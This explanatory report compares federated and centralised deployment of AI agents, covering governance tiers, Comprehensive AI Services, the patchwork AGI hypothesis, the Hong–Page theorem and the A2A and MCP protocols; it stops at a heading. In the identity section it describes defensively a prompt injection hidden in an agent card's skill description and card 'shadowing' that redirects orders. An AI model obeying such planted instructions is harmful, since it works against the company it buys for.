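# Will AI agents be deployed as federated ecosystems or as centralised single agents?

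## What federated and centralised mean for AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in many steps. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Some people use personal agents to check in to flights or manage their online accounts.

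Researchers and companies disagree about how AI agents will be deployed. Some expect an ecosystem of many agents with different owners, which find each other and do business under shared protocols and rules. Others expect most of the work to go to one capable agent, or to a team of agents that one company directs. The first arrangement is usually called "federated" and the second "centralised". These terms are useful in an argument only once it is clear what counts as one agent and what exactly one party might centralise.

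### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The software first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

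An AI agent chooses its steps as it works instead of following a sequence written in advance. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop, so it does not count software that has a language model but no such loop as an agent.

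A model's context is the text it is given at each step. Context grows with every tool call, and each model has a limit on how much it can take in. Near the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and Claude Code does much the same. Anthropic warns that this can remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Two copies of the same model with separate contexts are two agents, because neither has the text the other is working from.

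An agent has three parts: a model, tools and a harness. The model only produces text. The tools act on the world by running commands, searching the web, querying databases or making payments. The harness is the software between them that builds the prompt, executes the tool calls, trims the context and, in many products, pauses for a person's approval. Writers use these terms differently, but the differences don't affect the dispute over federated and centralised agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish the harness from the "scaffold", the software that gives the model its tools and memory, while Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines the harness itself as a scaffold.

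More importantly, an agent's parts can come from different suppliers. Codex's harness works with any model server that implements OpenAI's interface, and its users can add outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent whose model, harness and tools come from three suppliers is still one agent. Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs the model and a company that puts it to use as jointly deploying a single agent.

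### Four properties that the dispute runs together

People arguing about "single-agent" and "multi-agent" futures mix up four properties that vary more or less independently: how many agents there are, who coordinates them, who owns and governs them, and whether they run on the same model.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which a single loop does all the perceiving, planning and acting, however many tools it has and however often it reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has two or more agents, which must be able to affect what the others do or know, whether through a message, a call to another program or a shared folder.

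The number of agents is partly a design choice. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members all run on one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the workflow. They showed that a single agent can play all the roles in turn and produce the same distribution of transcripts as the team, because at every step the model receives the same instructions and history in both arrangements. The argument assumes that the tools are deterministic, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs, and that the model picks its words by a fixed rule or from shared random numbers.

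It also needs every role to work from the same running history, which limits where it can be used. A buyer and a supplier who each have a secret reserve price cannot merge their two agents into one without revealing those prices. The number of agents is largely an engineering decision when one party owns the whole team, but not when the parties have secrets to keep from each other.

Coordination is a separate matter. Kim and colleagues compare four ways of connecting a team:

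- In an independent system the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs.
- In a centralised system an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and assigns the parts, sits between all the others, and every message passes through it.
- In a decentralised system every agent can exchange messages with every other, in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid system has an orchestrator and some direct exchange as well.

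"Centralised" here describes the route that messages take. In the dispute over deployment, it means that one party controls the agents. A system can easily be centralised in one sense but not the other. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, one research team set the prompts, tools and computing budgets for every system, including the ones they label decentralised. If an orchestrated team beats a debating team in such a test, that is evidence about how an owner should arrange its own agents, but very little evidence about whether one company's agents will displace an ecosystem. Conversely, a marketplace where rival firms' agents trade may route every message through a hub although no single firm owns the agents.

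The dispute is mostly about ownership and governance. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent in the system. It sets their objectives and permissions, controls the channel they communicate through, and can apply any safeguards it chooses to all of them. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

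Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole. The rules have a contractual side (obligations, liability, how to settle disputes) and a technical side (message formats, identity checks, monitoring). Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes smoothly between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems because both countries work within a common international framework. The participants' interests may coincide, as when banks pool signs of fraud, or conflict, as when sellers undercut each other. Two divisions of one firm can also count as separate organisations if their interests differ.

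The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party may set them for everyone. Including the second arrangement makes "federated" a very broad term. Under this scheme, a closed platform whose owner decides which agents may enter and on what terms still counts as federated, because the sellers run their own agents. Yet the owner holds much of the power. Someone who predicts federation and someone who predicts that a few platforms will dominate could therefore be describing the same marketplace.

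In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents meet without a common governing authority. An agent may not know who its counterpart works for, or even whether the counterpart is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise starting from distrust, though participants can voluntarily follow common standards. New risks appear at each tier, and a single organisation can apply fewer of the remedies on its own.

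*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) combines the number of agents and their governance into a single progression with three stages: the single agent, the closed multi-agent system under one plane of control, and the open system in which agents from different developers work together. This order suits the paper's purpose of analysing security, but it could mislead as a forecast of deployment because it suggests that companies will use multiple agents internally before their agents interact with those of other companies. Two single agents with different owners can interact even if neither owner has built a multi-agent system.

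The last of the four properties is the model each agent runs on, which ownership doesn't determine either. Xu and colleagues call a team homogeneous if all its agents run on one model and heterogeneous if they run on several. A single company can mix models, for instance by using a cheaper one for simple jobs. Two rivals can rent the same model from the same vendor without knowing it, and Reid and colleagues point out that neither can check unless their agreement requires disclosure. So an ecosystem with thousands of owners might still depend on a few model vendors, and its agents might share blind spots.

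### Four cases

| Case | Number of agents | Who coordinates | Who owns and governs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent with subagents | One main agent, plus the subagents it starts | The main agent | One user or company (singular) | Usually the same; the user can choose others |
| An insurer's router and specialist agents | Several, often with one active at a time | The router, within a set procedure | The insurer (singular) | The insurer decides |
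| A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent | Two | Neither side; they negotiate | Two companies under a standing agreement (federated) | May coincide by chance |
| A personal agent on the open web | One, plus any it meets | Nobody | The user governs only the user's own agent (open) | Unknown beyond the user's own |

Claude Code is an example of the coding case. Its main agent can pass a side task to a subagent, which it starts and directs. According to Anthropic, the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. Passing work from one agent to another is called a handoff. This is a multi-agent system, but all its agents act for one principal (the person or organisation for whom an agent acts). It would therefore count as an ecosystem in a tally of "multi-agent deployments" but as centralised in a tally by ownership.

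Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, the insurer's system of seven agents. In its example, a storm cuts power to an Adelaide home for 20 hours, and the owner claims 250 Australian dollars for spoiled food. A planner agent starts the workflow, a coverage agent checks the policy, and a weather agent checks whether the storm happened.

Systems in which a router directs each query to a specialist are often closer to a single agent than they sound. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries in 2026, found that the router typically makes one handoff, passing on the whole original context, and that often only one agent is active at a time. If the agents also share a model, the system is close to one in which, Xu and colleagues argue, a single agent could play every part.

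The negotiation case has been only partly realised. The company Pactum supplies agents that bargain with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, but Reid and colleagues report that people still negotiate for the suppliers. The personal agent is further along. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets users send agents onto the web to check in to flights and work through customer-service systems, with no register of the parties they may deal with.

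### Why both forecasts can come true

The insurer's row in the table is correct only while claimants are human. If a policyholder's personal agent files the claim, the system includes an agent that the insurer neither chose nor controls. Reid and colleagues caution that companies may wrongly class such systems as singular. They list Allianz's Nemo as a federated deployment because trusted customers, or those customers' AI browsers, connect to it after accepting terms of use. Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) suggests that the shift from human claimants to agents has begun.

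A multi-agent system can arise without anyone designing one. If a vendor sells a personal assistant and an insurer builds a claims agent, each with a single loop and good tools, a customer who connects them creates a multi-agent system with two owners. If most agents look like this in a few years, almost every product will be a single capable agent, as some people expected, but the products will interact as an ecosystem, as others expected. The opposite mixture is just as possible. A company could run a thousand subagents that never deal with anyone else's agent, which would be a fully centralised multi-agent system.

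Some disagreement remains once the terms are clear. It is unclear how much valuable work involves systems with different owners. When it does, the other owner may offer only a web form or a database, which an agent can use as a tool. Many firms are then involved, but there is no ecosystem of agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard by which agents find each other and delegate tasks, is useful only if there is another agent to find. In its strong form, the centralised forecast is that there rarely will be, which conflicts with the ecosystem view.

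### Prediction and recommendation

Predicting what companies and consumers will deploy is different from recommending what they should deploy. Costs, product releases and usage records are relevant to the prediction. The recommendation depends on who can stop a system that goes wrong, who is responsible for the damage and who holds the power. A person can expect an open ecosystem and dread it, or expect a few companies to control most agents and argue for federation for that reason.

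Writers on the subject often combine predictions with recommendations. Wibowo and Polyzos describe an "Internet of Agents" as now emerging and urge designers to build safety into its architecture from the start. Even if their prediction failed, the advice would still be sound for any agents that did interact. Reid and colleagues are more guarded. They describe the patterns they found in the market as "not a forecast of its destination" and set out safeguards for each tier without urging companies towards a particular one.

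The two questions do overlap in one respect. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there, whatever its technical capability. If so, advice can change the outcome, because companies that heed a warning and keep their agents in-house make the ecosystem smaller. But sometimes a company's customers make the choice for it, as when an insurer's policyholders start sending agents to file their claims.

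## The case that agents will form an interconnected ecosystem

The idea that advanced AI will be a network of cooperating systems is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers tended to picture very capable AI as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed starting from the tasks AI would do, and called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services.

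### Comprehensive AI Services

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a bounded task on request. A translation system translates the text it is given and then stops, even if translating well requires a good deal of knowledge about history and chemistry. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Drexler compared the range of possible tasks to a surface and the services to tiles of different sizes that cover it. When no existing service covers a task, a development service creates one that does. Services that could cover any task in this way would together amount to general intelligence, though none of them would have to be a general agent.

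Drexler saw little reason to build a general agent in addition to specialised services. People want things like spacecraft designs and medical care, and an agent would need the same skills as the services to supply them. He also thought specialisation was efficient. Organic chemistry and financial management share little knowledge, so merging them into one system gains little. The merged system would still have to divide the work internally, where developers would find it harder to inspect.

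Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that work divides neatly into separate services. For example, writing the comments meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way, and Ngo couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build one system that has them all. Ngo did agree with Drexler that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything at least as well as people.

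Large language models have since confirmed much of this objection. In his review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He also accepted that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. But he argues that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can turn a general model into a specialist with extra training on a narrow subject, or just with a prompt, and the specialist may be cheaper and more reliable at its task.

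This reply preserves the forecast of many specialised services, but if the specialists are one model with different instructions, a single supplier could provide them all. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is mainly a forecast about how work is divided, and it never depended on there being many owners. His 2019 report described automated AI research as compatible with both strong and weak centralisation.

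### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to agents. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that a developer will build AGI as a single system, which it can then test. The paper suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general individually but have complementary skills and pass each task to whichever agent is best placed to do it.

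The network might become general slowly, as its members gain skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator at all if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack. The paper raises the concern that nobody would notice straight away, because tests of individual agents would miss a capability that only the group has. It suggests watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. It presents this scenario as plausible and worth preparing for, but doesn't estimate its probability.

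Their example is a financial report. Agent A, an orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone.

The main difference between B, C and D in this example is their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could write the same report in one loop. Even if the work were split, one company could own all four agents. Supporting the hypothesis therefore requires one reason why skills and tools would stay spread across many agents, and another why those agents would have different owners. Tomašev and colleagues cite uneven skills, the cost of the best models, dispersed knowledge and the falling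 cost of connecting agents.

### Uneven skills

Models can reason at the level of a doctoral student on hard problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that harnesses widen the differences between agents. A developer who writes a harness for one field builds in that field's knowledge and procedures, often at the expense of other work, so two agents can have different strengths even if they run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues also note that, when they wrote, most models could only manage software tasks that would take a person less than three hours.

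That last piece of evidence is out of date. Leading models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the length of a job is now a much weaker reason to split it between agents. The models' skills could still be uneven, since success at long programming tasks doesn't guarantee competence at other work.

The bigger difficulty is that the patchwork hypothesis requires networks to reach general capability before any single agent does, and every improvement in single agents shortens the period in which that can happen. Better models also improve the networks built from them, so the hypothesis depends on the best network staying more capable than the best single agent.

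Tomašev and colleagues argue that society would need rules for interactions among agents even if each agent were general on its own. This seems right, and it means that an ecosystem could form even if the patchwork hypothesis is false. The agents would then interact for reasons other than a lack of skill.

### The cost of the best models

The economic argument is that frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for the great majority of tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support large numbers of specialised agents, with software that routes each job to a suitable one. They describe AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than something somebody builds.

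However, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. How this affects specialist agents depends on what it costs to find, check and connect one.

Suppose a general model does a job for $13 and a specialist does it for $2.60, a saving of $10.40. If both prices fall 13-fold over the next year, to $1 and 20 cents, the specialist is still five times cheaper but saves only 80 cents per job. If using the specialist also adds $2 of checking and integration to each job, the customer saves $8.40 per job in the first year but loses $1.20 per job in the second. If the $2 is instead a one-off cost spread over many jobs, the specialist remains worthwhile, and a customer who runs 13 times as many jobs in the second year saves as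 much in total as before.

The paper anticipates the objection that frontier models will become cheaper, and replies that specialists may still cost slightly less. This reply is weak because the trouble of using another supplier can easily outweigh a small saving. A better reply could draw on Epoch's measure, which tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. The newest models may stay expensive while older capabilities become cheap, in which case there will always be a "good enough" option well below the top price.

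Falling prices also make large populations of agents affordable. After a 13-fold drop in price, the same budget buys 13 times as much work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the intelligence of a network may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions. That gain could matter more than the savings from specialisation.

The cost argument is good evidence that companies will mix models, but weak evidence that they will hand work to each other's agents. The cheap models may not be specialists, and any specialists may belong to the same company.

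### Dispersed knowledge

Tomašev and colleagues also draw on the economic idea that useful knowledge is spread among many people. In a financial market, each trader acts on private information and incentives, and prices combine the effects of their trades into information no single trader could have worked out. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form similar systems.

The case for an ecosystem depends heavily on what kind of knowledge is dispersed. A developer can teach a general model tax law by training it on the relevant texts, but training won't show it which holiday a particular stranger would be willing to give up, or give it permission to use another company's laboratory.

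*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same authors, develops this second kind of case. It argues that science would remain collaborative even if individual agents could do every part of it. Research can require instruments, simulators and data that belong to different organisations, so an agent working for one organisation would need some way to pay the others. Physical work has similar limits because a robot can only be in one place at a time. Its agent might pay a robot already nearby to do a job, and a third agent might sell both of them information about where other robots are.

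In the paper's most everyday example, two people's assistants try to book the same hotel accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach, and the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and the one that gives way receives a payment, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user.

This is the strongest of the economic arguments because better models don't weaken it. However capable the two assistants become, they still act for different people who want the same room. It is also the only economic argument that leads directly to agents with different owners. Its weakness is that the other side may not need an agent. A laboratory could sell its data through an ordinary interface, and the hotel could auction the room. The guests would only need negotiating agents if their preferences were too complicated to express as a bid.

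### Cheaper connections

Agents with complementary skills can't combine them unless they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider two standards critical to their scenario: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. They suggest that such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If deploying and connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls to nearly zero, they think adoption could be very fast, possibly faster than the development of safeguards. They also note that electricity and information technology were slow to bring benefits because firms first had to reorganise around them.

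A2A supports the forecast more than MCP does, because it is more specific to ecosystems, while MCP helps a single well-equipped agent at least as much as it helps a network. Even so, a common message format removes only part of the difficulty of dealing with an unfamiliar agent. The customer still has to judge whether the agent is competent and find out who will pay if it fails.

Van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* describes how a fully connected system could work. Individuals, companies and public institutions would own agents that find each other, form alliances and trade services over shared infrastructure, while all the intelligence stayed with the agents and their owners. Van der Schaar contrasts this with current practice, in which agents typically work in isolation or in fixed roles. The proposal shows that some researchers want such a network and have thought about its parts, but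 not that customers will pay for it.

### The argument from diversity

Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, reach a similar conclusion without relying on prices or ownership. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they argue that diverse groups of agents will be better at producing major scientific discoveries than any single superintelligent agent, for the same reasons that scientific communities do better than lone researchers.

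They claim three benefits for diverse groups:

- **A broader search.** Members with different methods look in different places and can extend each other's work. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick, working with other tools, developed into the double helix.
- **Sustained exploration.** A diverse group is slower to settle on a promising but wrong answer. Most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept the bacterial hypothesis alive, and by 1984 there was decisive evidence for it.
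- **Parallel pursuit of competing aims.** Careful researchers keep a field reliable, and speculative ones produce breakthroughs. One investigator can rarely do both well, but a community can contain both kinds.

These histories make the benefits plausible, but they are cases that ended well, so they don't show how often diverse communities spread their effort over ideas that fail. Singer and Garzino Demo base a more general argument on a mathematical result.

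### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers. They argued that this happens because the best performers in a large pool tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value V. A problem solver is a rule φ that takes a solution x and returns a solution φ(x), which may be the same one. The theorem needs these conditions:

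- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, there is one best solution, and no two solutions have the same value.
- A solver never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and applying the same solver twice has no further effect, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
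- One solver has the highest average performance.
- Members of a team take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
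|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 achieves an average value of 0.75 and the other two about 0.69 each. Adding copies of Solver 1 changes nothing, because they all stop at b. But Solvers 2 and 3, though weaker individually, average about 0.81 together, which is more than any number of copies of Solver 1. Starting from a, Solver 3 moves to b and Solver 2 moves to c. All three solvers together always reach d.

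The example also shows the limits of diversity. Solvers 2 and 3 can never get from c to d, however different they are, so the team needs Solver 1 for that step. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having a member who is more able where the others fail, and that "diversity" is a misleading name for this.

Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) makes the more basic criticism that the original statement of the theorem left out a condition, that no two solutions have the same value, and shows that the theorem is false without it. With the condition restored, she considers the theorem trivial, because it compares a team that includes every solver with a team of copies of one solver. For example, if each throw of a die selects one of six solvers, fifty throws will almost certainly select all six at least once, and a team with all six always succeeds, by assumption. After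 10,000 throws, the fifty best performers selected will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails, also by assumption.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which ten random solvers from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team. She attributes the advantage to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. According to Romaniega, published replies to Thompson by Kuehn and by Singer, who co-wrote the AI paper, focus particularly on the simulation.

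Later work leaves the general question open. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while individual ability tended to matter more for difficult technical and mathematical problems. The finding about ability weakens an argument about scientific breakthroughs, many of which involve difficult technical problems.

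Singer and Garzino Demo write that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform" experts on sufficiently difficult problems, which is a stronger claim than the theorem establishes.

### Does the theorem apply to AI agents?

One of Thompson's objections applies less to software than to people, because a company can easily run fifty copies of one model, while an employer can't hire fifty copies of one job applicant. But the copies don't behave quite as the theorem requires. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, and a team of copies can do better than one copy.

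The theorem's condition that everyone values solutions in the same way is more of a problem for the ecosystem forecast. A research team with a common goal meets this condition, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent rank the possible prices in opposite orders, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem doesn't require separate agents either. In Romaniega's example, a single agent that knew the methods of Solvers 1 and 2 and tried both would reach d from every starting point. The result supports using varied methods, and a network of agents is only one way to get them.

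Singer and Garzino Demo reply that a single model can't supply enough variety. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts of the network, and Drexler had cited a translation system of this kind as evidence that AI learns to divide labour without instruction. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that developers train these parts together towards one objective, so the parts share blind spots. They have the same doubt about asking a model to criticise its own work. If its training data lacked information about a chemical interaction, for example, the model will probably still lack that information when it acts as critic.

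They suggest three ways to make agents differ: more randomness in the output, prompts that assign different perspectives (an economist and a political theorist studying the same crisis, for example), and models with different training data or architectures. They expect using different models to be the most effective way to stop agents making the same mistakes. But they also think different prompts can give agents running on a single model the benefits of diversity, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about self-criticism. They give no measurements of how much any of these methods reduces shared errors.

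Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But a network of copies may be both easy to coordinate and likely to fail all at once, even if many companies own its agents.

Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that AI groups avoid most of the problems that diversity causes among people. Agents don't resent each other, and they can explore many approaches in parallel, so the remaining drawback is extra computation, which is often negligible. This seems too optimistic, because even without resentment, agents can lose important details when they hand work to each other.

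Advocates' best argument for a true ecosystem is that groups of agents can work independently. In a hierarchy, a cautious managing agent might reject a strange idea before anyone had developed it. Separate groups can each pursue their own approach, publish results to a shared database and let others try to replicate them. One laboratory could set up such groups itself, but it would have to avoid steering them all in the same direction.

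### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always come from social organisation, and that the popular image of one machine improving itself to godlike ability is "almost certainly wrong". In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) drew a similar lesson from biology, where intelligent things tend to be made of simpler parts that are also intelligent to some degree.

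Evans and colleagues argue from history that each earlier jump in intelligence created a larger social unit, and they expect AI to continue the sequence. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge they hadn't discovered themselves. Writing and bureaucracy then made institutions more capable than their members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

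One weakness of the analogy is that people need societies partly because each person learns slowly and can't copy what another person knows, while AI developers are less constrained. As Drexler observed of self-driving cars, a developer can pool the experience of a whole fleet and use it to improve every vehicle. AI companies can therefore use training to achieve some of what human societies achieve through communication.

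Evans and colleagues also report experimental evidence that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, work through problems in something like a conversation, with different perspectives that question and correct each other. The researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern and concluded from how accuracy on hard problems changed that the conversation helps cause the models' success. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and in related experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational.

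This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but the debate took place inside single models. The same finding could also support the view that one capable agent will do most of the work, since it suggests that a model can gain at least some of the benefits of a group on its own. Evans and colleagues respond that today's models produce only a single conversation, whereas effective human groups have specialists, hierarchies and several discussions at once. They expect agents facing a hard problem to copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results, with copies making further copies where necessary.

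Even a very large society of this kind could have one owner. The case for many owners comes from a different part of their account, in which eight billion people work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents in constantly changing combinations. Those people and their organisations will want different things and will disagree, however intelligent their agents become.

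## How a federated ecosystem would be built

If people and organisations with different aims each run their own agents, those agents need ways to agree on work and sort out what went wrong. Designers of agent ecosystems mostly work from the same principles. Agents should be able to find each other (discovery) and communicate whoever built them (interoperability). Each should have a verifiable identity and only as much authority as its task requires (limited delegation). Agents should be able to pay each other, and good conduct should count in an agent's favour. Records should let people trace what happened, and the damage from any failure should be contained.

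Two open standards provide most of the interoperability. MCP connects agents to tools and data, and A2A connects agents to one another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a way to avoid building a separate adapter for each combination of agent and tool. Ten agents and twenty tools might need 200 adapters without a standard, but only 30 implementations of MCP, one for each agent and tool.

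Google published A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. The current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An **agent card** is a file that describes an agent and explains how to reach it.
- A **task** is a unit of work with its own ID and a current state.
- A **message** carries text, files or structured data between the agents.
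- An **artifact** is what the task produces, such as a report or a quote.

A2A treats every agent as opaque. One agent can give another a job without seeing its model, tools, memory or plans.

An example purchase shows how much these standards determine. Suppose a bicycle maker needs 2,000 wheel bearings. The purchasing manager asks an assistant agent to get them, and the assistant passes the job to a buying agent, which may spend up to £5,000 without approval. The buying agent then has to deal with a supplier's sales agent for the first time.

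### Finding the supplier

The A2A specification requires every agent that accepts work to have an agent card. The sales agent's card would list the supplier's name, the addresses where the agent takes requests, its skills and the login methods it accepts. The supplier can also offer logged-in customers a fuller card, perhaps listing extra skills or higher usage limits.

The buying agent can find the card at a standard address on the supplier's website, in a catalogue of agents, or in settings that someone at the bicycle maker has already entered. The address helps only if the agent knows which website to visit, and the settings only if a person has already chosen the supplier. To find an unfamiliar supplier, the agent needs a catalogue, which A2A doesn't provide. A2A also doesn't define a shared vocabulary for skills, so if one supplier lists "bearing supply" and another "rotational components",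 the buying agent's model has to work out whether they sell the same thing.

Any supplier can use A2A, but the operator of a popular catalogue could still decide which suppliers most buyers see. AGNTCY, an open infrastructure project for agent identity and discovery, is building a federated directory and a common format for describing skills, which would make it easier for several catalogues to coexist.

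### Checking identities

A criminal could copy a genuine supplier's card and change only the address, so that orders go to the wrong place. The second part of Ghumare's guide reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this "shadowing". A card's text also goes into the buying agent's context, so a hostile supplier could hide an instruction, such as to ignore cheaper offers, in the description of a skill.

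A2A lets a supplier sign its card digitally so that a buyer can detect tampering. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, and signs it with a private key. The buyer's software puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has altered a single character of the address, the check fails.

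However, a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved the card. Criminals can sign cards too, so the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the holder. A signature also does not protect against hostile instructions that the signer wrote.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a further check, a credential called the Agent Badge. It contains the agent's card and can tie that card to an account in the company's existing login system, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. No central authority has to issue badges, and a buyer can verify one without having dealt with the supplier before. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes similar credentials for qualifications. A credential signed by an independent laboratory could prove that the laboratory has certified the supplier's bearings, which an ordinary login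 can't do.

The supplier also needs to know who is buying. Under A2A, the sales agent must authenticate every request, but the buying agent must get its login details outside the protocol. This can be laborious between companies. According to AGNTCY, someone has to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret, so a company with 20 agents and 50 suppliers could face 1,000 registrations.

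A draft internet standard would remove most of this work. An agent would identify itself with a web address, and the supplier's login server would fetch the agent's details and public key from that address. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) already recommends this method over its previous one.

### Agreeing a price

The buying agent sends a message asking for a quote. The sales agent opens a task, gives it an ID and reports progress through a fixed set of states, including "working", "input required" and "completed".

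Meanwhile, the buying agent uses MCP to look up its own company's data. One MCP server holds stock levels and another holds past invoices, which show that the company last paid £2.60 per bearing. A header in each request names the tool being called, so the company's network gateway can block a forbidden call without reading the rest of the message. The sales agent may also be using MCP to check its warehouse, but the buying agent can't see whether it is.

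The sales agent asks for £2.90 per bearing, £5,800 in total, and sets the task to "input required". The buying agent offers £2.60, or £5,200, and the sales agent agrees. If the sales agent had marked the task as completed when it sent the quote, A2A would have rejected the counteroffer, because a completed task can't receive further messages. The buying agent would have needed a new task, which it could have linked to the old one with a shared context ID.

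A2A specifies how agents send these messages, but it has no special message for an offer or an acceptance. The companies therefore have to decide when an exchange of text becomes a contract.

They also have to protect their own secrets. The buying agent has last year's price and its spending limit in its context and could reveal both to the sales agent. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification barred the software that hosts an agent from sending such data elsewhere without the user's consent, but its developers have to build that safeguard.

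### Who may approve the order

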